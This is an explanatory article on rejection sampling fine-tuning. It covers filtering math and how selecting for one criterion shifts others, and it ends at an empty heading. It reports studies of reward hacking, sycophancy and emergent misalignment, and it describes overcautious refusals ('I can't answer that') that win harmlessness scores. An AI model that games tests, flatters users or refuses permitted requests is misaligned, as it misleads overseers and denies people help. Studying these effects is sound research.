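# Rejection sampling fine-tuning with one objective and with several: filtering for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness

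## How rejection sampling fine-tuning works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that pass a test, and trains a model on them by ordinary supervised learning, which makes similar answers more probable.

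In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert counts rejection sampling fine-tuning among the most widely used and least documented techniques in its area. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls it standard for training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The test for keeping an answer differs between projects, but it usually measures only one property, such as whether a calculation is correct or whether a second model rates the answer highly.

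### The procedure

The developer starts with a set of prompts, often reused from an earlier stage of supervised training, although Lambert warns that reusing them can cause some overfitting. For each prompt, the model generates n candidates, which are sampled answers that have not yet been kept or discarded. The temperature setting controls how much the candidates differ by spreading or concentrating the model's probabilities.

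Each candidate then gets a score on a criterion, such as correctness or helpfulness. Where a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short script can compare the candidate's final answer with it and return 1 or 0. No script can check whether advice is helpful, so there the score comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, under which the chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

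$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of one point between two responses' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. The formula uses only gaps between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't set a common zero across prompts. Its predictions are also not especially reliable. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained agreed with people on about 73% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% of comparisons of assistant replies.

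An acceptance rule uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep. It can keep every candidate that passes, only the highest scorer for each prompt, or the highest scorers in the whole pool. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four candidates for each. Taking the best candidate for each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Taking the best five of all twenty gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6. Pooling is risky with a reward model of the kind just described, because a low score may reflect the prompt rather than the answer.

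Keeping every candidate that passes skews the training set toward what the model could already do. If the developer draws eight candidates per prompt, a prompt that the model answers correctly 90% of the time contributes about seven training examples. One that it answers correctly 5% of the time contributes 0.4 on average, and in two cases out of three it contributes nothing. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which studies a recommendation task, limits this imbalance by keeping only the first passing candidate out of eight. Prompts with no passing candidate still drop out.

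The pass rate is the share of candidates that the rule keeps, and it determines how many candidates must be sampled for each training example. In *Marathoner* (2026), a large model attempted 53,000 computer tasks once in each of three software environments. Of those 159,000 attempts, 40,820 succeeded. That is a pass rate of about 26%, or roughly four attempts per example. A different, smaller model was then trained on the successful attempts. Using one model to generate samples and another to learn from them is a common variant of the method.

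Training uses the same loss that developers apply to answers written by people. If $D$ is the set of kept prompt–answer pairs and $y_t$ is the t-th token of an answer, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Lowering $L$ raises the probability of each kept answer, token by token. Rejected answers appear nowhere in the sum, so all the information about quality enters through the choice of $D$.

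Filtering can matter a great deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 on self-generated task records, once with a filtered set and once with an unfiltered set, using 1,181 examples each time. The model averaged 0.421 over five benchmarks with the filtered set and 0.205 with the unfiltered set, which was lower than its score before fine-tuning.

The developer can stop there or sample again from the new model. Some versions keep training the latest model, while others retrain the original on the new samples each round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, preferred to restart from the original because it did about as well on the target task and much better on tasks outside the training set. Either way, further rounds stop helping fairly soon. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *B-STAR* that earlier methods stopped improving after three to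 five rounds, and that in their own mathematics experiments the model's correct answers grew steadily more alike.

### What the filter does to the model's probabilities

For a pass/fail test, one line describes the kept answers. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the sampling model's probability of answer $y$, and let $\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]$ equal 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Kept answers follow the distribution

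$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]$$

and $Z(x)$ is the pass rate on that prompt. Singh and colleagues derive a more general version, in which kept answers follow the model's probability multiplied by a non-negative reward; a reward of 0 or 1 gives the formula above. Minimizing the supervised loss pulls the trained model toward $q$, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it would reproduce $q$ exactly.

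Suppose a model solves a certain problem by algebra 30% of the time, solves it by listing cases 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other half. Filtering for correctness removes the wrong answers, so algebra accounts for 60% of the kept answers and listing cases for 40%. The ratio between the two methods is still three to two, because filtering multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $1/Z(x)$. The same holds for any other feature on which passing answers differ.

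The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling is a way to draw from a target distribution $f$ when one can only draw from another distribution $g$. One finds a constant $M$ such that $f(y) \le M g(y)$ everywhere, draws $y$ from $g$, and accepts it with probability $f(y)/(M g(y))$. Accepted draws then follow $f$ exactly. If $f = q$, $g = p$ and $M = 1/Z(x)$, the acceptance probability is 1 for every answer that passes and 0 for every answer that fails, so a pass/fail filter is rejection sampling with a deterministic accept step.

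Papers on language models also use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which draws n candidates for a prompt and keeps only the one with the highest score. This does not fit the textbook definition, because whether a candidate survives depends on the others drawn. Liu and colleagues argue that best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model, and they apply the textbook rule to reward-model scores instead. They accept a candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted, and $\beta$ is a number the developer sets. At their usual setting of 0.5, a candidate one point below the maximum has a 14% chance of being accepted. As $\beta$ falls toward zero, only the top scorer survives, which is the same as best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, the rule accepts everything.

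Best-of-n can also be used without training. A service can generate sixteen answers to every question and show the user only the best one. Fine-tuning on the best answers moves the extra computation into training. The model then generates one answer per question, and if training went well, that answer is roughly what best-of-16 would have produced.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

Researchers measure the size of such a change by KL divergence. For each answer drawn from the new distribution one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, many papers had used the expression $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as though it were the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an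 upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, p\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the winning answer. With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Exponentiating these values shows that a winning answer becomes, in geometric mean, at most about 1.9, 6 or 24 times as probable as it was.

If training reproduced the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, a second round of best-of-4 with the same reward model would give the distribution of the best of 16 draws from the original model, and a third round the best of 64. Real training is imperfect, but this shows how repeated rounds with a small n can have the effect of a much larger one.

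The gap between the true divergence and the bound depends on the answers. Beirami and colleagues consider two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as n grows. The divergence is also limited with pass/fail tests. Every passing answer's probability is multiplied by $1/Z(x)$, so the divergence of $q$ from $p$ is exactly $\log(1/Z(x))$, which is 1.39 at a pass rate of one quarter, however many candidates the developer draws. The bound is nearly exact when scores are finely graded and answers are long and each so improbable that no two draws coincide, as is usual when a reward model ranks free text.

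### From correct answers to high scores

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the first well-known version, filtered on correct answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning and then an answer for each question, and they kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. They assumed, without checking, that reasoning is better when it leads to a right answer. For questions the model had missed, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the result with the hint removed. On a test of commonsense questions the model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. STaR took only the model's most probable answer to each question, so it did not sample several candidates, which became central in later work.

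Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 candidate solutions for each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, then kept one for each distinct list of equations. A seven-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five were different, and training on those raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions per problem, but fewer than three were different, and its accuracy did not improve. The variety of correct solutions evidently mattered more than their number. Training the smaller model on solutions pooled from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%.

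In 2023 two groups filtered samples with a reward model instead of an answer key. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used best-of-n sampling. It sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the current model on the kept responses, and repeated these steps until the reward stopped rising. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness but gave each response a single score, so the filter could not treat the two separately.

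In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) kept every candidate translation whose reward-model score exceeded a threshold. They trained several times on the same batch of samples, raising the threshold each time, before sampling again. On German–English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 under plain supervised training to 83.1 after two rounds of sampling. Human raters preferred all the ReST models to the supervised one, but ranked the ReST models differently from the reward model. They rated a single round of sampling best, even though the reward kept rising after it.

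Both kinds of filter are still used, and Llama 2 is a well-known example of filtering with a reward model. Developers now often combine rejection sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generates four candidates per query, and a fresh model is then trained on about a million filtered examples before entering the second stage.

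### Why developers choose it over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes, and uses the same scores to raise the probability of high-scoring answers and lower the probability of low-scoring ones. Dong and colleagues point out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, typically holds four models in memory at once: the one in training, a frozen copy for reference, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. Their method loads one model at a time, has few settings to tune, and uses supervised training, which is more stable. Gulcehre and colleagues note that because rejection sampling fine-tuning separates sampling from training, a developer can read the kept answers before training on them, and may notice that the reward model has been giving high scores to bad answers.

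Rejection sampling fine-tuning can perform nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several algorithms and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 23.6%. RAFT, with correctness as the reward, reached 52.3%, and PPO reached 52.5%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, reached 56.3%, and a version of RAFT with two corrections borrowed from reinforcement learning reached 56.1%. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but then its answers became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

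Learning only from positive examples may make training more stable, but it discards every failed attempt. Xiong and colleagues suspect that pushing a model away from every answer with a wrong final result is a crude signal and can destabilize training. Slinko and colleagues, working on software repair, found that dropping failed attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%, while keeping them as context and excluding from the loss only the steps that a second model judged to be wrong raised it by 3.7%.

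### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The filters so far have used one criterion, but developers of assistants want at least two, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer is helpful to the extent that it assists the user with their task. It is harmless to the extent that it avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people and harm to the environment, the kinds of harm listed in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In practice, human raters' interpretations determine what both words mean. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used two separate sets of comparisons. In one, workers chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and compared the results for harmlessness.

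Suppose a user writes, "My neighbor's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" One candidate response names a sedative and a dose. Another is a one-sentence refusal. A third explains that sedating someone else's dog could kill it, and suggests keeping a record of the noise, speaking to the neighbor and, if that fails, complaining to the council. A reward model for helpfulness may well score the first candidate highest, since it answers the question as asked. One for harmlessness may score the refusal highest, since it carries no risk. Best-of-3 on either score alone then discards the third candidate, which most people would want the model to learn from.

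Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that some models became much less useful because training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The paper notes that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on provocative prompts, and that a model learns it more easily than it learns to be helpful. Those models were trained with reinforcement learning, but a filter that ranks candidates by the same score would favor the same replies.

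How does filtering on one criterion affect the trained model's performance on the others? When scores on several criteria are available, which acceptance rule should combine them, and how many more samples will that rule require?

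## Predicting what a one-criterion filter does to another objective

Filtering for correctness can raise, lower or leave unchanged the share of well-behaved responses in a training set, depending on how correctness and good behavior are correlated in the model's own samples. A developer can measure this correlation before training.

### The covariance identity

Let $h(y)$ be some second property of an answer, for instance 1 if it is well behaved and 0 if it isn't. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if the filter keeps the answer and 0 if it discards it. The average of $a$ over the model's samples is then the pass rate $Z$. Discarded answers add nothing to $E[ha]$, the average of the product, so the average of $h$ over kept answers is $E[ha]/Z$. Subtracting the average of $h$ over all samples gives

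$$E[h \mid \text{kept}] - E[h] = \frac{E[ha] - E[h]\,E[a]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,a)}{Z}$$

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if kept answers have a higher average $h$ than discarded ones, negative if they have a lower one, and zero if the two averages are equal. The derivation doesn't restrict $h$, so the identity holds whether $h$ measures politeness, length or harmlessness.

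Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 70 are well behaved, and the filter keeps the correct ones. Given only these totals, anywhere from 30 to 60 of the kept answers could be well behaved. If the two properties are unrelated, 70% of the kept answers, or 42, are well behaved.

| Answers both correct and well behaved | Covariance | Well behaved among the 60 kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
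| 36 | −0.06 | 60% | −10 points |
| 42 | 0 | 70% | none |
| 48 | +0.06 | 80% | +10 points |

In the first row, the covariance is 0.36 − 0.60 × 0.70 = −0.06, and dividing by the pass rate of 0.6 gives −0.10. The smallest possible overlap, 30, would leave the kept set 50% well behaved, and the largest, 60, would leave it 100% well behaved. We can therefore predict very little about the filter's effect from knowing only that a model is right 60% of the time and behaves well 70% of the time.

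The same shift equals the share of answers discarded, multiplied by the difference in $h$ between kept and discarded answers. With an overlap of 36, 60% of the correct answers and 85% of the incorrect ones are well behaved, a difference of −25 points. The filter discards 40% of the answers, so the shift is 40% of −25, or −10 points.

For a given negative correlation, a stricter filter lowers the mean of $h$ more. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $a$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of $h$, the mean shifts by $\rho\,\sigma_h\sqrt{(1-Z)/Z}$. When 70% of samples are well behaved and the correlation is −0.1, a filter that passes half of the answers lowers that percentage by about 5 points, and one that passes a tenth lowers it by about 14. Drawing more candidates under the same pass/fail rule enlarges the training set but does not change the expected shift.

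Evolutionary biologists know the identity as the selection part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to some members leaving more descendants than others and a part due to descendants differing from their ancestors. A filter makes some answers more common but doesn't edit them, so only the selection part remains. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. They also checked it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, which let them calculate every average exactly. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, yet an unrewarded trait became more common when it was concentrated among good answers and less common when it was concentrated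 among bad ones.

Frank argues that restating a change in the form of the Price equation can reveal what drives it, though he agrees with biologists who dismiss the equation as a tautology that it is true whatever the facts are. He also discusses a more practical limitation, which is that the equation alone cannot follow a population through several rounds of selection. The covariance measured on the original model may not hold for the trained model, so a developer who filters repeatedly has to measure it again each time.

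### Best-of-n with two correlated scores

Best-of-n has no fixed set of passing answers, but the identity needs only a small change. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that choosing the highest scorer among $n$ candidates shifts the average of $h$ by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(h,\,U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

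The factor $n\,U^{n-1}$ multiplies an answer's probability, as $a/Z$ did in the pass/fail case. For n = 16, it is 16 for the highest-scoring answer and less than 0.001 for an answer with the median score.

The calculation becomes very simple if the score $s$ used for selection and the second score $h$ follow a joint normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from their means, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Then

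$$h = \rho\,s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation unrelated to $s$. Picking the candidate with the highest $s$ does nothing to $\varepsilon$, which still averages zero. The winner's $h$ therefore shifts on average by $\rho\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that reduces to

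$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a draw below $x$. The values, from the table and fitted curve in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, are 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Papers often use the upper bound $\sqrt{2\log n}$ instead, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states alongside the exact expression. At n = 16 the bound is 2.35, a third too high.

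A correlation of −0.3 between helpfulness and harmlessness then lowers average harmlessness by 0.31 standard deviations at n = 4, 0.53 at n = 16 and 0.70 at n = 64. If 10% of the model's ordinary answers fall below some minimum standard of harmlessness, about 22% of the best-of-16 winners do. The loss also builds up over repeated rounds. Three perfectly trained rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-64, so the first round would lower harmlessness by 0.31 standard deviations, the second by another 0.22 and the third by another 0.17.

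Some evidence suggests that a single reward score behaves roughly as the calculation assumes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. A formula derived for choosing among independent normal draws using noisy information explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. The calculation also assumes that a second score varies linearly with the first, which this result does not test.

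A bend near the top of the helpfulness scores could make a big difference, because a best-of-16 winner comes from the top tenth of scores 81% of the time. Suppose 80% of answers in the lower nine tenths are harmless, but only 50% of those in the top tenth are. Overall, 77% are harmless and the correlation is just −0.12. The straight-line formula predicts that 68% of winners will be harmless, but the actual figure is 56%.

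### What the identity leaves out

The identity is exact for the answers in the training set. The trained model is another matter, and its total change on a given mix of prompts has two parts:

$$E_{\text{new}}[h] - E_{\text{old}}[h] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,a)}{Z} + \big(E_{\text{new}}[h] - E[h \mid \text{kept}]\big)$$

The last bracket is the gap between what the model does after training and what it was trained on. It can't be calculated from the samples alone.

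Suppose a filter selects correct answers to mathematics problems, and $h$ measures harmlessness. Practically every answer to a mathematics problem is harmless, so $h$ hardly varies, the covariance is about zero, and the kept answers are about as harmless as the original samples. This doesn't show how the model will respond when someone asks for a sedative to put in a neighbor's dog's food. The training set contains no such request, so the loss has no term for it, and the model's reply can change only as a side effect of what it learns from mathematics.

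Even within the subject of the training set, the filter changes the mix of prompts. When the developer keeps every passing candidate, the covariance splits into a part within prompts and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,a) = E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(h,a \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(E[h \mid x],\,Z(x)\big)$$

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct and 80% well behaved, and half are hard, with 10% correct and 40% well behaved. Suppose also that correctness and behavior are unrelated among the answers to any one prompt. Then 60% of all sampled answers are well behaved, compared with 76% of the correct answers the filter keeps, because nine tenths of the kept answers come from easy prompts. But a model that learned the kept answers perfectly would still behave well 80% of the time on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones, so the 16-point gain exists only in the training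 set.

Prompts with no correct candidate drop out of the training set. With eight candidates each, that would happen to 43% of those hard prompts. If the model tends to bluff or become evasive on the missing prompts, the training set contains no examples of how to respond to them.

How far a model generalizes beyond its data is harder to quantify, and an experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how wrong a prediction can be. They trained a half-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on correctness. They varied how often the hint was right across training runs, from 10% to 90%. They then measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong, on 512 questions where every hint was wrong. Models trained with hints that were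 right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints barely affected models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints.

When the hint is right 90% of the time, agreeing with it is usually correct, so selecting for correctness also selects for agreement. On the test questions, agreeing with the hint is always incorrect, so a developer who had measured the covariance between agreement and correctness only on questions like those would have predicted that rewarding correctness reduces sycophancy. The covariance has to be measured on the prompts used in training, and even then its sign may not hold for the prompts that matter later. Soubki and colleagues reproduced the measured changes to within 0.033, but they used each updated model's probabilities to do it, and they describe their equation as a way to account for changes after the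 fact, not to forecast them.

Training a model on its own output can also change its behavior, whatever the filter selects. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found large changes even where scores were almost unrelated to misbehavior. Lambert's companion code for rejection sampling offers a way to separate this effect from that of selection. It pairs each run on the highest-scoring answers with a run on the same number of randomly chosen answers, and only the difference between the two runs is due to selection.

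### Estimating the association before training

A developer can pick 100 prompts at random from the planned training set, sample four answers to each at the planned temperature, and score all 400 answers on both the filter's criterion and $h$. For a pass/fail filter, the predicted shift is the average of $h$ over the passing answers minus its average over all 400. With the proportions of the 36-answer case, where the true shift is −10 points, 400 independent answers would give a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real margin is somewhat wider. Using more prompts with fewer answers each would narrow it.

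Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers. Pooling answers across prompts can even give the correlation the wrong sign. For example, provocative prompts may draw low scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which produces a positive correlation across the pool even if the more helpful candidates for each prompt are more harmful. Subtracting each prompt's average from its candidates' scores before calculating the correlation and standard deviations avoids this problem.

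Subtracting the averages leaves 300 independent pieces of information out of 400. If the measured correlation is −0.3, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.19, and the predicted loss at n = 16 is between 0.34 and 0.71 standard deviations, which is precise enough to show that there is a problem. If the measured correlation is zero, the interval extends down to −0.11, so a loss of 0.2 standard deviations remains possible.

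A useful check is to look at $h$ in the top tenth of adjusted scores, where most best-of-16 winners come from. Only 40 of the 400 answers are there, so a developer who plans to use a large n should draw the full n candidates for at least some prompts and inspect the winners directly. Both scorers may also share a bias, such as favoring long answers, which would make the two criteria seem to agree more than they do.

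Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that such a measurement predicts the direction of change better than its size. Soubki and colleagues picked 15 patterns of activity inside a two-billion-parameter model and measured how each correlated with reward before training on mathematics. The five with the most positive correlations generally became stronger during training, the five with the most negative generally became weaker, and five with correlations near zero ended close to where they started. The size of the change varied considerably between patterns.

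Rare behavior requires a different approach because 400 samples will contain only about four instances of something that happens 1% of the time. For each question in which the user stated a false belief, Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all the answers with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then ran best-of-n on ordinary samples from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

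Samples produced on instruction show the direction of the effect but not its size, which also depends on how often the model misbehaves unprompted. If $h$ marks the bad behavior and $p$ is its natural frequency, the shift under a pass/fail filter is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(Z_{\text{bad}} - Z_{\text{good}}\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z_{\text{bad}}$ and $Z_{\text{good}}$ are the pass rates of answers with and without the behavior. If 90% of bad answers pass and 60% of good ones do, a behavior found in half of the samples rises to 60% of the kept set. One found in 1% of them rises to 1.5%.

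## What happened to other objectives when one criterion was filtered for

Training a model on a filtered set of its own answers also changes behavior that nobody selected for. In experiments, some faults became rarer and others more common. The covariance between the filter's score and a fault explains only part of this, because several of the same changes appeared when the experimenters trained on every answer without filtering.

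### Training faulty models on their own answers

The effect of filtering on a fault is hard to measure when a model rarely shows that fault. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, therefore first fine-tuned copies of seven open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to give each copy one of four faults.

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing it properly, for instance by writing code that handles only the known test cases. Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency to give harmful answers after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice. To induce sycophancy, Africa and Mani trained models on about twenty exchanges in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. These proposals were all correct, but the trained models also confirmed wrong ones 78% of the time on average. The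 fourth fault was a spurious correlation. In the training data, every restaurant review that mentioned ambiance had a positive rating, and the models learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive rating.

Each faulty model then answered a new set of prompts, 500 in the paper's worked example. Africa and Mani used one of seven methods to turn the answers into training data, trained the model on that data, and measured the fault again. They call all seven methods consistency training, because each pushes a model's answers to agree across several attempts at a prompt or several versions of it.

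Only three of the seven methods discard any answers. One samples three candidates and keeps the one to whose tokens the model assigns the highest average probability. Another generates three candidates with different decoding procedures and uses a separate ranking model to choose among them. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer to the same question in another format. Two other methods train on everything they generate, after the model has either revised its draft or attached a score to its answer. The remaining two train the model to respond to a prompt that invites the fault the way it would respond to a neutral version of that prompt.

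The table shows how often each fault became rarer. The first results column gives the totals Africa and Mani report, and the other two come from adding up their counts for individual methods.

| Fault | All seven methods | Without the two paired-prompt methods | Only the three that discard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 runs | 64% of 120 | 56% of 66 |
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | 53% of 135 | 52% of 81 |
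| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | 50% of 133 | 44% of 79 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | 25% of 134 | 26% of 80 |

The paper reports a total of 602 runs, but its tallies by fault add up to 682. They differ because the tallies include 160 runs of the paired-prompt methods, while the total includes only 80.

In the last column, which is the most relevant to rejection sampling fine-tuning, only sycophancy is clearly different from 50%. Much of the headline improvement in reward hacking came from the paired-prompt methods, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs without any filtering.

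Across the five methods that train on generated answers, in models of up to 20 billion parameters, on average reward hacking fell by 9.1 percentage points, emergent misalignment by 1.8 and the spurious correlation by 0.3, while sycophancy rose by 4.2. Results varied so much from run to run that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B accounts for nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, which contributes about 4.0 of the 4.2-point average rise if the five smaller models are weighted equally. In the instruction-tuned version, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. Only a small share of runs reduced sycophancy, which suggests that the problem was wider than one model, although the remaining share includes runs with no change.

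The results also depended on model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, but they treat these results as exploratory because they used only one random seed per configuration. A developer could not safely assume that a method that reduced a fault in a small model would also reduce it in a large one.

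### How much of the change came from selection

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when choosing the highest score makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with the fault among those that score $s$:

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, the chance that the best of $k$ independent candidates has the fault never decreases as $k$ grows, so it is at least as high as for a single draw. This is because the highest of $k$ scores tends to rise with $k$, and the fault is at least as common at higher scores. If $\eta$ never increases, both results reverse. The covariance identity for best-of-n gives the size of the shift at a particular n, and the proposition adds a condition that fixes its direction for every n.

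Suppose the fault appears in 20% of the answers that score in the lower half and 40% of those that score in the upper half. A single answer drawn at random has the fault 30% of the time. The highest-scoring of four answers comes from the upper half 15 times out of 16, so it has the fault about 39% of the time. With sixteen candidates the rate is 40%, and drawing more cannot raise it further.

A developer can estimate $\eta$ before training by grouping candidates by score and counting the faulty ones in each group. Africa and Mani did this and found that in most cases the share of faulty answers barely changed with score. For reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter model, with candidates scored by the separate ranking model, the share ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten score groups. Selecting on that score could have moved the rate by a few points at most, far less than the 23-point rise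 in reward hacking at that model size.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. Africa and Mani measured how reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B changed with the number of candidates per prompt. When candidates were selected by the model's own confidence, reward hacking fell by 17% with one candidate, about 20% with four and 10% with sixteen. With one candidate there was nothing to select from, but the reduction was almost as large as with four.

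They also replaced half of the training answers with answers from other models. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction, which fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. The two starting figures should have been about equal, since neither involved any replacement. Differences of about five points may therefore be noise, but the effect of changing the source was much larger.

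Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training text as a whole. Training on a model's own unselected answers can change the model if the answers were sampled at a temperature below 1 or were the most probable ones, as they mostly were in these experiments. Both methods make the model's most common responses more common still. Answers sampled at temperature 1 would have no effect on average, because the model already gives each of them the probability with which it appears.

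This could also help explain why sycophancy behaved differently from reward hacking, even though they started out at similar rates (78% and 76%). Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A procedure that favors the most probable response would strengthen a single pattern more easily than many different ones. Africa and Mani make a similar argument about stable and unstable behavior. They found that the KL divergence between the training answers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

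They nevertheless attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection and scoring. As a control, they trained models on the single most probable answer to each prompt, and sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points with four of the five other methods and fell by 1.7 points with the fifth.

That evidence is suggestive at best. Only one of the paired comparisons with the control was statistically significant, and the control differed from most of the other methods in temperature. The two largest increases came from the method in which the model revised its answers and the one in which it scored them, and neither method discards any answers. The score curves for sycophancy were also roughly flat, so under the proposition, selection should have changed sycophancy little. It is safer to attribute the increase in sycophancy to the procedures as a whole than to their filters.

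### Filtering with an outside reward model

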